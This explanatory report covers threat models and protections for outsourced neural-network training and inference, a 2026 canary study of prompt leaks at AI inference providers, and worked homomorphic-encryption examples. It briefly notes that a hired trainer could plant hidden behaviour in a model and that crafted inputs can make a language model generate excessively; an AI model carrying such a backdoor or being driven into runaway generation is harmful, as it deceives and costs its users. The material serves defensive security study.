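# Security of outsourced deep learning: threat models, security requirements and privacy-preserving training and inference

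## What is outsourced, who may attack, and what must be protected

Outsourced deep learning means using another party's computers to train or run a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. Both can require specialised hardware that most organisations lack, so they send their data to a party that has the hardware and get a result back.

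Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, distinguish data at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use in a computer's memory. Standard encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary software must decrypt data before calculating with it, and whoever controls the machine can look into its memory. That person can also copy the weights or send back something other than the agreed result.

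Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a chest scan shows a tumour, and a company has trained a network that classifies such scans. The company owns no data centre, so it rents machines from a cloud operator. The clinic sends the scan to the cloud, where the company's program runs and returns a label such as "suspicious" or "clear". The clinic must keep its patient's information secret. The company has spent most of its money on the network's weights and doesn't want anyone to copy them. The cloud operator wants the fee the company pays, and has no particular reason to protect the scan or the weights.

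### Roles and arrangements

In this example, the clinic is the client and has the data, the company is the model owner and has the weights, and the cloud operator is the compute provider and has the machines. Irregular, a security company that studied such systems with the AI developer Anthropic, also counts three parties in a typical AI service. One organisation may hold two of these roles. A large AI developer with its own data centres is both model owner and compute provider, and a bank that trains its own network on rented machines is both client and model owner.

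In the most common arrangement, a client uses the owner's model over the internet. The owner can then see the client's data, and so can the provider if it is a different firm. The owner is also at risk, because a client who sends enough queries may be able to reconstruct part of the model from the answers.

When an owner rents machines, the weights sit on someone else's hardware. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that a rogue administrator with full privileges can inspect raw memory and extract customers' prompts or the weights. "The cloud" may also be more than one firm. The *Security Model* documentation from Cohere, which sells hosted language models, distinguishes the infrastructure provider, which supplies the computers and the network, from the serving software that runs on top.

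A client may instead hire a trainer, handing over a dataset and getting back weights that it can run anywhere. The trainer could keep the data or a copy of the model, skip some of the work it billed for, or plant a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of models sold as a service, treats intermediaries as a separate party. These are aggregation platforms and gateways that relay requests between customers and providers. Suppose the clinic buys its access through a reseller, such as a medical software vendor, which forwards each scan to the company. The reseller can read every scan. It can also send the scans to a cheaper model while charging for the better one, and the clinic can't tell without some extra mechanism.

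### Six techniques

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The clinic encrypts the scan, the cloud adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and only the clinic has the key to decrypt the result.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. *Deep Learning on Private Data* (Riazi, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) describes the additive form, in which every piece but the last is a random number and the last is chosen so that all the pieces add up to the original number. Secret sharing is a main component of secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let parties jointly compute a function while revealing only its agreed output.

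A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip or server meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Data enters and leaves it encrypted, but the program inside works on unencrypted data at close to normal speed.

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running inside a TEE. The clinic's software checks the signature before sending the scan, so that the scan does not go to a lookalike program.

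A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a network with fixed weights produced a given answer, or that a training run followed the agreed procedure. The owner does not have to show the weights.

Differential privacy adds randomness so that one person's data can change the probability of any output only within a set bound. In its usual form, it limits what a published result or a trained model reveals about the people in the data, but the party doing the computing still sees all the data.

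### Why the two kinds of layer matter

A network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is linear. The layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list *Wx*, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the entries in *x*. The convolutions in an image classifier, which slide a small set of weights across the picture, are also weighted sums. The layer then applies a nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Another is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A classifier usually ends with a softmax so that its output can be read as probabilities.

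Designers cannot drop the nonlinear functions, because two linear layers in a row, *W*₂(*W*₁*x*), equal one linear layer with the weights *W*₂*W*₁. A hundred linear layers would therefore be no more expressive than one.

Linear steps are easy to protect because they preserve sums. Suppose one value in the scan is 5, and the clinic splits it into 12 and −7 and gives one piece to each of two servers. (Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a single piece looks random.) To multiply the value by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own piece, giving 36 and −21, which add up to the correct result, 15. The servers don't need to communicate for this step. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't preserve sums. If each server applied it to its own piece, the results would be 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 5. To compute ReLU correctly, the servers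 must jointly work out the sign of a number that neither of them holds, which takes a protocol with many messages.

The other defences also handle linear layers more easily than nonlinear functions such as ReLU. HE supports addition and multiplication directly, but comparisons, exponentials and divisions need an approximation or another method. A TEE can hide *x* from a fast outside processor by sending *x* + *r*, with *r* random, and subtracting *Wr* from the returned *W*(*x* + *r*), but no comparable subtraction works for ReLU. Most zero-knowledge proof systems also work on additions and multiplications, so proving a ReLU takes far more computation than evaluating it.

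Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 cryptographic systems for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They write that matrix products account for most of the computation in an unprotected run. Under encryption, softmax and similar functions become the main source of overhead, because a product with known weights needs only a short chain of successive multiplications under HE or a single round of messages under MPC. However, multiplying two secret quantities, which transformers do in every layer, requires more work than multiplying by known weights.

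Linear operations can still take up much of the running time. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) cites EncFormer, in which they took more than 75% of the running time on fast graphics processors over a long-distance network. This is only one system in one setting, but the result is consistent with the structure of the work. Matrix products need few rounds of communication and little circuit depth, but they involve an enormous amount of computation, which accounts for a larger share of the running time once designers have reduced the nonlinear steps.

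### Who may attack

Cryptographers classify attackers by what they are willing to do. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* that a server's operator may deviate to save money rather than out of curiosity, by computing lazily and returning random results. A covert adversary falls between the semi-honest and malicious types and will cheat if the chance of getting caught is low enough. Protocols for covert adversaries guarantee that cheating is detected with a chosen probability, which is useful when a provider caught cheating would lose its customers.

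Most research on private inference assumes that the parties are semi-honest. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 make this assumption, 4 withstand malicious parties, and for 3 the assumption is unclear. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives the usual reasons for it. Providers have money and reputation at stake, so arbitrary cheating is unlikely; protected hardware already limits what either side can do; and earlier work made the same assumption. Concern for reputation is some reason to trust a company's official conduct, but much less reason to trust one underpaid administrator or to rule out quiet corner-cutting that no customer can detect. The hardware argument holds only to the extent that the hardware is secure, and the use of the assumption in earlier work is not evidence of how providers behave.

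In *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on proving protocols secure, Lindell (2017) calls the semi-honest adversary a very weak model. A protocol secure only against such adversaries may break completely if a party merely picks its random numbers non-randomly. He still considers the model useful when the parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their data turns up elsewhere. This might be true of a clinic dealing with a reputable company. Li and colleagues note that converting a semi-honest protocol into one that withstands malicious parties adds heavy computation and communication.

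Collusion, in which several parties pool what they have seen, is a separate question from honesty. Riazi and colleagues describe a simple way for a weak device to hand its work to two servers. The device combines its data, bit by bit, with a random string of the same length, using the exclusive-or operation, which yields 1 wherever the two bits differ. For example, data of 1011 and a random string of 0110 give 1101. One server gets 1101 and the other gets 0110. Each string alone reveals nothing about the data, but combining them with the same operation recovers 1011. The protection therefore depends on the two operators not sharing their strings. Mathematics cannot guarantee this, because it depends on firms, courts and employees, and two servers from one cloud company would be a poor choice. Das and colleagues warn that a design with a non-colluding helper can have the same reported running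 time as a two-party design but give a weaker security guarantee.

The "provider" in a threat model can also be one of three kinds of attacker. An insider is an employee with legitimate access to the machines. Without special hardware, according to Cohere, the infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory. An intruder breaks in from outside and may gain the same powers, but is not restrained by a contract or reputation. (The next section covers breaches at AI providers in 2026.) A physical attacker has access to the equipment itself and can put a probe on the wires between processor and memory. The distinction hardly matters for HE, because the key never leaves the clinic and nobody at the data centre can obtain anything readable. It matters a great deal for a TEE, because a chip that withstands hostile software may still be vulnerable to physical tampering.

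Researchers in different areas also assume different attackers. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers studying cryptographic inference assume a curious provider, while those studying model theft assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim. A defence that is secure under one of these assumptions may offer no protection under the other.

### What it means to learn nothing

A definition of privacy has to separate what the other party knew beforehand from what it learned through the protocol. The company in the example already knows that the file is a chest scan, that most such scans are clear, and perhaps that the clinic specialises in smokers.

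The standard solution is simulation. A protocol is private if each party could have produced everything it sees during the run from its own input and output alone. Suppose the clinic sends its scan under HE. The company sees only encrypted numbers and, by agreement, gets no output. An algorithm without access to the scan can encrypt a blank image of the same size. If no feasible computation can distinguish the resulting ciphertexts from the real ones, the company learns nothing from the real ones that it could not have learned from fakes it made itself. The algorithm that produces the fakes is called the simulator, and a security proof consists largely of constructing one.

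Lindell states this for two parties with inputs *x* and *y*, who want the outputs *f*₁(*x*, *y*) and *f*₂(*x*, *y*). A party's view is its input, its random numbers and all the messages it received. For semi-honest parties there must be an efficient simulator *S*₁ such that

*S*₁(*x*, *f*₁(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view₁(*x*, *y*),

and another for the second party. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. The full definition compares each side together with the outputs of both parties, which matters when the function itself involves chance. In the example the clinic is the first party, *x* is the scan and *y* the weights. So the clinic's view must be reproducible from the scan and the label, and the clinic learns nothing about the weights beyond what the label implies.

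The definition protects only the process, not the output, which is a large exception. If the parties agree that the clinic will receive a full list of confidence scores, a protocol that delivers them counts as perfectly private, even if the clinic can infer a great deal about the weights from those scores. The definition also doesn't protect the size of the data, since the simulator had to know how large a blank image to encrypt.

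A semi-honest party uses its real input, but Lindell notes that a malicious one can substitute any other. The company could therefore follow the protocol correctly while using cheaper weights than it advertised. A protocol secure against malicious parties guarantees a correct computation on the weights the company supplies, but ensuring that these are the advertised weights requires an additional mechanism.

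### The requirements

Secrecy comes first in nearly every account. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the training data, the trained model, and the queries and their results as the things to keep secret. Riazi and colleagues turn much the same list into three requirements: the server that trains the model should not see users' sensitive data, the server that runs the model should not see users' queries, and users should not see the server's model. Without the last requirement, private inference would not be a problem, because the company could send the clinic its weights and the clinic could run the model itself. Companies refuse to do this because the weights are their competitive advantage.

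All three of these requirements concern secrecy, and none would stop a server from returning an incorrect result. Li and colleagues give broader definitions for a TEE-equipped cloud. In secure outsourced training, the client supplies a training procedure Φ and an encrypted dataset Enc(*X*). The server returns an encrypted model Enc(*M*) and a proof Γ that it carried out Φ. Correctness means that *M* = Φ(*X*), the same model the client would have obtained by training locally. Privacy means that the server learns nothing sensitive about *X* or *M*. Integrity means that the server must carry out Φ.

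Secure outsourced inference has the same structure. The server holds a model *M*, receives an encrypted input Enc(*x*), and returns an encrypted answer Enc(*y*) with a proof. Correctness means that *y* is the answer the model would have given if run locally, and privacy covers both *x* and *y*. If the server does not own the model, the model must also be sent to it encrypted.

The clinic's case needs that last provision and more. The cloud must not learn the scan, the label or the weights; the company must not learn the scan or the label; and the clinic must not learn the weights. Das and colleagues count 49 of 62 existing systems that protect both the input and the model's weights, though the architecture usually stays visible.

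Integrity guarantees that the returned result is what the agreed computation produces, whereas correctness, as Li and colleagues define it, means that the protected computation matches the plain one when all parties follow the protocol. Designers often sacrifice a little correctness deliberately by replacing an awkward nonlinear function with a simpler one. Only 7 of the 62 systems reviewed by Das and colleagues run the original model exactly, while 40 approximate it and 14 modify it. A clinic may therefore receive a result that has integrity but comes from a slightly different network, and it ought to ask how often the two networks give different results on real scans.

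Outsourced computation needs freshness as well as integrity, meaning that results and program state must be current. An operator might reset a protected program to an earlier state or replay an old message that was valid when it was sent. For example, the operator could return last week's "clear" result for this week's scan, and every signature on it may still check out.

Availability means that the service answers when the clinic needs it. Luqman and colleagues say that no cryptographic measure secures it, and that operators rely on backups and redundancy. The cloud provider can always shut the service down. Zhou and colleagues pair availability with bounded cost, because an attacker can craft inputs that keep a language model generating far longer than it should, which raises the bill for whoever pays for the request. Few studies address this requirement. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and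 colleagues sampled, 44.2% concern whether a model follows its rules, while 13.3% concern service integrity, availability and accountability combined. They included only representative studies of rule-following, so the imbalance across the whole field is probably greater.

Outsourcing must save the client work, and this requirement makes the others difficult, since a client who computed everything locally would need no protection. The definition in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) requires that checking a result take substantially less work than computing it. In their protocol, the checking time grows with the length of the output, which is tiny for a one-word label. Parno's talk of the same title adds that the client must first do a one-time preparation that grows with the size of the whole computation, so the protocol saves work only after many uses.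 If preparation takes time *s*, one check takes *v* and one local run takes *c*, the client starts saving time after *s*/(*c* − *v*) runs. If preparation takes as long as 10,000 local runs and a check takes a tenth of a run, that is a little over 11,000 runs.

This yardstick only partly fits the clinic, which does not have the model's weights and so cannot run the model itself. The clinic can instead compare the protected service with an unprotected one, and the gap between them remains wide. Das and colleagues project that one private pass through a language model of 70 billion weights, which yields a single token (a word or part of one), would take minutes to hours.

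### One requirement does not bring another

Encrypted inference can keep the input secret and still return a wrong answer. Suppose the clinic sends its scan under HE with a public encryption key, as is common. The cloud cannot read the scan, but it can discard it, encrypt the word "clear" with the clinic's public key, and send that back. The clinic decrypts a well-formed answer and has no sign that anything went wrong.

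A service can also guarantee integrity without confidentiality. If the clinic sends a readable scan, the company can run the promised network and return the label with a valid zero-knowledge proof that the network produced it, but the server has still read the scan and may have saved a copy. "Zero knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights to the clinic, and it does not limit what the server sees while computing. Zhou and colleagues accordingly list user confidentiality and service integrity as separate goals and treat cryptographic inference and verifiable serving as separate families of defence.

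A system can likewise meet one of the other requirements without meeting the rest. If the company lets the clinic download the weights, the scan stays private but the weights are no longer secret. A service can keep all data secret and prove that every answer is correct, yet be offline when it is needed for an operation. A TEE with attestation is attractive because it is designed to provide both secrecy and integrity with modest overhead. But Li and colleagues list ways to attack it, including observing a program's timing or memory access pattern and resetting its state.

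The clinic also cannot freely choose its protection. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers and application developers can deploy 20 by themselves without changes to the service. The other 30 need the provider's cooperation, and they include every cryptographic or hardware mechanism in the sample. A clinic that wants to keep its scans from the provider must therefore find one willing to rebuild its service, or settle for a written promise. This is usually zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after serving the request.

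## Plain outsourcing under a no-retention promise: the 2026 canary test

Most customers of hosted models use none of the six techniques described above. The provider runs the model on readable prompts, and the customer relies on the provider's security and on a contract, which may promise zero data retention. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested this arrangement on widely used commercial services. They found that prompts leaked through break-ins, prying resellers and a model developer's own systems.

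### What the promise covers

OpenRouter, one of the aggregators mentioned earlier, forwards each request to an inference provider, the firm that runs the model. OpenRouter's definition of ZDR rules out only "routine" storage, so content that may show child sexual abuse, for example, can still be kept for review and reporting. A provider may also hold repeated parts of a prompt in a memory cache, which OpenRouter does not count as retention. The promise does not cover web search and other add-on tools, since third parties with their own policies may run them. A looser tier, Safety Retention, is for providers that keep some data to monitor misuse (a later section deals with this). OpenRouter may also route a self-serve customer who asks for ZDR to this tier, unless the customer has excluded it in the settings.

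When a customer marks a request as ZDR, OpenRouter sends it only to endpoints on its ZDR list, where an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. The flag therefore affects only where the request goes, and deletion depends on the provider. OpenRouter compiles the list from providers' policies and from special agreements with some of them. If it cannot establish a policy, it assumes that the endpoint both stores prompts and trains on them. This is a sensible precaution when a policy is missing, but it doesn't help when a provider breaks its stated policy.

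Plain outsourcing fails the previous section's simulation test because the provider's view contains the whole prompt, so even a semi-honest provider learns it. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to keep the data afterwards. It doesn't change the result, because the cryptographic definition covers everything the provider sees during the computation, including data it later deletes.

### Two million baited prompts

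A customer normally cannot tell whether anyone has read a prompt. HD Moore, the chief research officer of Dragos, tested for this with canaries, which are secrets planted so that any attempt to use them reveals that someone has read them. He published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). His team had sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web links and login details, including passwords and keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty, so the team could watch what a thief tried to do without losing anything.

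*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains why a canary can be traced to the prompt that leaked. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, sent once to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. Suppose the team puts a link ending in a long random string into a prompt on 3 August. Nobody could guess the string, and it appears nowhere else. If a computer requests that page on 6 August, that prompt leaked, and a person or program followed the link three days later.

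### Intruders at three providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest one, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). They tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

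Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The attackers used the stolen keys to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They listed storage folders, searched for more passwords, and tried to create their own users and switch on Amazon's hosted AI models. The data they took in the largest breach included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Cornelißen concludes that the attackers had access at the point where requests enter the service, which means that securing only the machines that run the model would not have kept them out.

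These were the outside intruders described in the previous section. The three providers may well have cared about their reputations and followed their policies, but that did not protect their customers' prompts.

In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, as quoted by Constantin. An intruder can copy the prompt while the model is processing it and keep that copy after the provider deletes its own.

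Deletion still limits how far back an intruder can reach. Suppose a provider normally stores prompts for *r* days and an intruder stays for *d* days before anyone notices. The intruder gets about *r* + *d* days of prompts without zero data retention and *d* days with it. If *r* is 30 and the provider catches the intruder after one day, zero data retention reduces the exposure from 31 days of prompts to 1. If the intruder stays 100 days, it reduces the exposure from 130 days to 100. The promise therefore helps most when the provider detects break-ins quickly, and these three providers had not detected theirs.

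### Sellers who switched on their logs

The second leak required no break-in and occurred on an inference marketplace that sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers listed models cheaply and turned on request logging, an ordinary feature of server software. Dragos traced these sellers to what looked like private individuals on home internet connections. According to Cornelißen, they opened the secret links in a browser and typed in the passwords by hand to try to log in as administrators. Another routing service was passing part of its traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it, so some customers used the marketplace without choosing it.

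Cryptographers would call these sellers semi-honest even though they tried stolen passwords, because as far as the accounts show they returned answers as agreed. The test did not examine whether they ran the models they advertised. Homomorphic encryption would have left nothing readable in their logs.

Reputation does little to restrain these sellers, since someone selling spare capacity from home risks losing only a marketplace account. Dragos also reported that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so a seller may already be involved in theft before receiving any prompts.

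### A laboratory that opened the links

One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". The systems also opened links in prompts sent through American providers that resell the laboratory's models, so a customer who dealt only with an American firm could still have a link opened by a company in China.

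The threat in this case is the model owner, even when the customer bought the service from a reseller. A protocol that assumed the reseller and the owner would not collude would have failed even if neither company meant harm, because the reseller forwarded the prompt to the owner.

Dragos did not name the laboratory in its write-up. According to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), Reuters reported on 26 November that the links had gone to models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), also citing Reuters, adds that Dragos itself had identified the company.

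MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. A security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax accepted that some of these requests were marked ZDR. It said it had since deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

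An automatic link scanner could well account for most of what Dragos saw. But giving that explanation amounts to admitting that MiniMax had stored part of a prompt, namely the link. A link alone can be sensitive, because many shared documents are open to anyone who has the address. The delay is also consistent with storage. The News International puts it at two to three days, and 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, at 40 to 130 hours. A scanner meant to block a dangerous page before anyone visits it would presumably work faster.

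Other observations fit less well. One secret link turned up 24 days after the request in a company chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and within two minutes six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. The link may have reached the chat innocently, if somebody investigating a log entry pasted it there. Visits to the links stopped on 22 October, but the researchers later saw attempts to download private software code that they had mentioned in prompts to MiniMax models. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the chat or the download attempts.

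American companies also opened links. Cornelißen mentions a large US provider that fetched a secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has an obvious reason to open a link when a customer sends it, but much less reason two months later.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so the figure of 125 is not a count of endpoints caught leaking. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting the canary method for continuous use, checking network paths for requests that providers pass on to third parties, and asking for validation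 before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status. These checks would be a change because they cover what providers do with a request as well as what their policies promise.

OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three providers: Together AI, Novita and Phala. (Phala reported an intruder on one of its servers, a case that belongs in the discussion of protected hardware.) OpenRouter did not name the three providers it had removed. Cornelißen points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

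Together AI's leak began when an AI coding agent, working on a public code repository, published an access token for a private one, where Together AI kept samples of customers' prompts. Someone used the token to download the samples and searched them for login details. The affected requests went to the open models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days in June and July. ZDR does prevent this kind of theft, because the thief took stored prompts and never touched a live request. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

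Novita said a routing fault had unintentionally sent some customers' requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's official service, and third parties may have read or stored the contents. It gave no dates. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of its models as exposed.

### Whom the promise binds

Novita's fault shows how easily a request can reach companies with which the customer has no contract. Suppose the software vendor that resells scan readings to the clinic uses an aggregator, the aggregator picks a hosting firm, and the hosting firm forwards some requests to the model's developer. Four companies can read a forwarded scan, but the clinic has a contract only with the vendor.

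The no-retention promise covers the developer only if the vendor obtained it from the aggregator, the aggregator from the hosting firm, and the hosting firm from the developer. Each company must also send the scan only where it said it would. If the developer keeps a copy, the clinic has no agreement with the developer to enforce and may not know the developer was involved. Dragos concluded that a privacy flag binds only the first company in the chain.

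Dragos therefore advises customers who use an aggregator to choose the providers behind it themselves and to check that the privacy settings actually change where requests go. It also advises them to avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the middlemen, though a breach at that company would still expose everything. Running a model on one's own machine removes the provider too. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

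### What a canary can miss

Dragos sells security products and services, so it benefits from finding that AI providers leak. It also named no providers, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same services or confirm which ones passed. But the finding has a fair amount of support from companies with no interest in exaggerating. MiniMax confirmed that its systems had opened links from ZDR requests, and OpenRouter stopped using three suppliers. This is better evidence that the leaks occurred than of their extent, for which Dragos's figures are still the only evidence.

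In those figures, "more than half" refers to prompts sent to one laboratory's models, and three breached providers out of an unstated number is not a rate for the industry. A used canary proves that a request leaked, but it doesn't always show where. Faisal writes that each use would reveal exactly which link in the chain was responsible, but this is true only if the researchers know the chain. They might not know it if a service quietly forwards traffic elsewhere, as the routing service did to the marketplace. An opened link also doesn't prove that a person read the rest of the prompt.

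The larger gap is in the leaks the test misses, because a canary reveals only leaks that someone acts on. A provider could store every prompt for years or train a model on them, and a careful thief could ignore any password that looked like bait. None of this would trigger a canary, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence that a provider has kept its promise. The test is especially weak for the clinic, because a chest scan contains no password to try or link to open, and somebody could copy thousands of scans without touching a canary.

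## Computing on encrypted data: from CryptoNets to Bel-0

If the clinic never sends a readable scan, it doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise. With homomorphic encryption (HE), the server runs the whole network on ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) that only the clinic can decrypt. Unlike the protocols that split data between parties, HE needs only one server, and the clinic can go offline during the computation.

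A fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme can carry out calculations of any length on encrypted data. Craig Gentry demonstrated the first in 2009 (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, 2026).

### Keys, noise and arithmetic

The clinic's software first generates a secret key. In a real scheme the key has thousands of numbers, but a toy version with one number works the same way. In this example the key *s* is 37, and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000, which keeps only the last four digits of every result.

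To encrypt the value 5, the software multiplies it by a scale of 100 and adds a small random error, say 3, which gives 503. It then picks a random number *a*, say 2,481, and hides the 503 by adding *as*. Since 2,481 × 37 = 91,797, the last four digits are 1,797, and

*b* = 1,797 + 503 = 2,300.

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*) = (2481, 2300). To decrypt it, the clinic computes *b* − *as* = 503 and divides by 100, which gives 5.03. Some schemes round this to 5. CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted neural networks use, leaves the small error in the answer.

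Cryptographers call the error noise, and the security of the scheme depends on it. Without noise, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted values could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. Recovering the key despite the noise is the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which nobody knows a practical way to solve when the key is long enough. CKKS relies on a variant called Ring-LWE, in which *a*, *b* and *s* are polynomials, because this makes the arithmetic much faster.

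The server adds two ciphertexts by adding their parts. Suppose the clinic encrypts 2 as (5120, 9644), with noise of 4. Adding this to the first ciphertext gives (7601, 1944), which decrypts to 7.07. The values add up to 5 + 2 = 7, and the noise adds up to 3 + 4 = 7. Multiplying the first ciphertext by a known weight of 3 gives (7443, 6900), which decrypts to 15.09 and has three times the original noise.

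Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. The server needs the product of the two decryption formulas,

(*b*₁ − *a*₁*s*)(*b*₂ − *a*₂*s*) = *b*₁*b*₂ − (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*².

The server can calculate all three coefficients without knowing *s*, but the ciphertext is now a triple instead of a pair, and decrypting it requires *s*² as well as *s*. The clinic therefore also generates evaluation keys, which contain encrypted forms of *s*² and similar quantities, and sends them to the server. The server uses them to turn the triple back into a pair, a step called key switching. Each client's evaluation keys depend on its own secret key, so the server needs a separate set for each client.

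### Levels and bootstrapping

Multiplication also uses up space. In the toy scheme, the product of the two hidden numbers is 503 × 204 = 102,612, which represents 10.2612 at a scale of 10,000 and no longer fits in four digits. Real schemes start with a far larger modulus. After each multiplication, the server divides the result by the scale to return it to its normal size, and the modulus shrinks by the same factor. If the modulus starts at 10²⁰ and shrinks 100-fold each time, eight multiplications reduce it to 10⁴.

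A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it can still undergo. The order of multiplication affects how many levels a computation uses. Multiplying eight encrypted numbers one after another uses seven levels, but multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs until one remains, uses only three.

When the levels run out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption formula under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with its levels restored, and the server never sees the value. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) write in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial for the database conference VLDB, that bootstrapping is often the main bottleneck for language models. In CKKS, it also adds a little error.

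### A small layer by hand

CKKS works with polynomials that have *N* coefficients, where *N* is a power of two, and can pack *N*/2 numbers into the slots of one ciphertext. With *N* = 65,536, one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers. Encrypting each number separately would waste most of that space. One addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once.

However, a layer has to combine different entries of its input, and slot-by-slot arithmetic can't combine numbers in different slots. The server lines them up by rotating the ciphertext, which shifts every number by a fixed number of slots and wraps those that pass one end around to the other.

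Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, whose weights have the rows (2, 1, −1), (0, −3, 1) and (2, 1, 0). The clinic packs the input *x* = (1, 2, 3) into one ciphertext. The server could compute each row separately, but it is cheaper to read the weights along their diagonals, wrapping round at the edge. This gives (2, −3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). The server multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the input:

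| Rotation | Encrypted input | Diagonal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, −3, 0) | (2, −6, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 2) |

The products add up to (1, −3, 4), the same result as the ordinary calculation. The server has used two rotations, three multiplications by known weights and one level.

ReLU would now turn (1, −3, 4) into (1, 0, 4), but the server can't tell which entry is negative. It can instead multiply the ciphertext by itself, which gives an encryption of (1, 9, 16) and uses another level. Squaring is nonlinear, so it keeps successive layers from collapsing into one. Because its outputs differ from ReLU's, the company must train its network with squaring from the start.

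Every rotation requires key switching, and Njungle and colleagues report that rotations take up more than half of total inference time. Much of the research on encrypted inference is about arranging the slots so that the server performs fewer rotations.

### CryptoNets and later image classifiers

CryptoNets was the first practical demonstration that a neural network could run on encrypted data. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues built it at Microsoft Research in 2016 to read handwritten digits. The network was shallow enough to stay within the encryption scheme's limit on successive multiplications, so it needed no bootstrapping. It used squaring in place of ReLU and classified about 99% of the test digits correctly.

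CryptoNets took about 250 seconds to make one prediction on a single computer, but it could classify 4,096 images in the same time, or about 59,000 an hour. It did this by packing its ciphertexts by pixel, so that the first held the top-left pixel of 4,096 different images, the next held the neighbouring pixel of each, and so on. This would help a hospital with thousands of scans to process overnight, but a clinic with one patient waiting would still wait 250 seconds, with most of the slots in each ciphertext empty.

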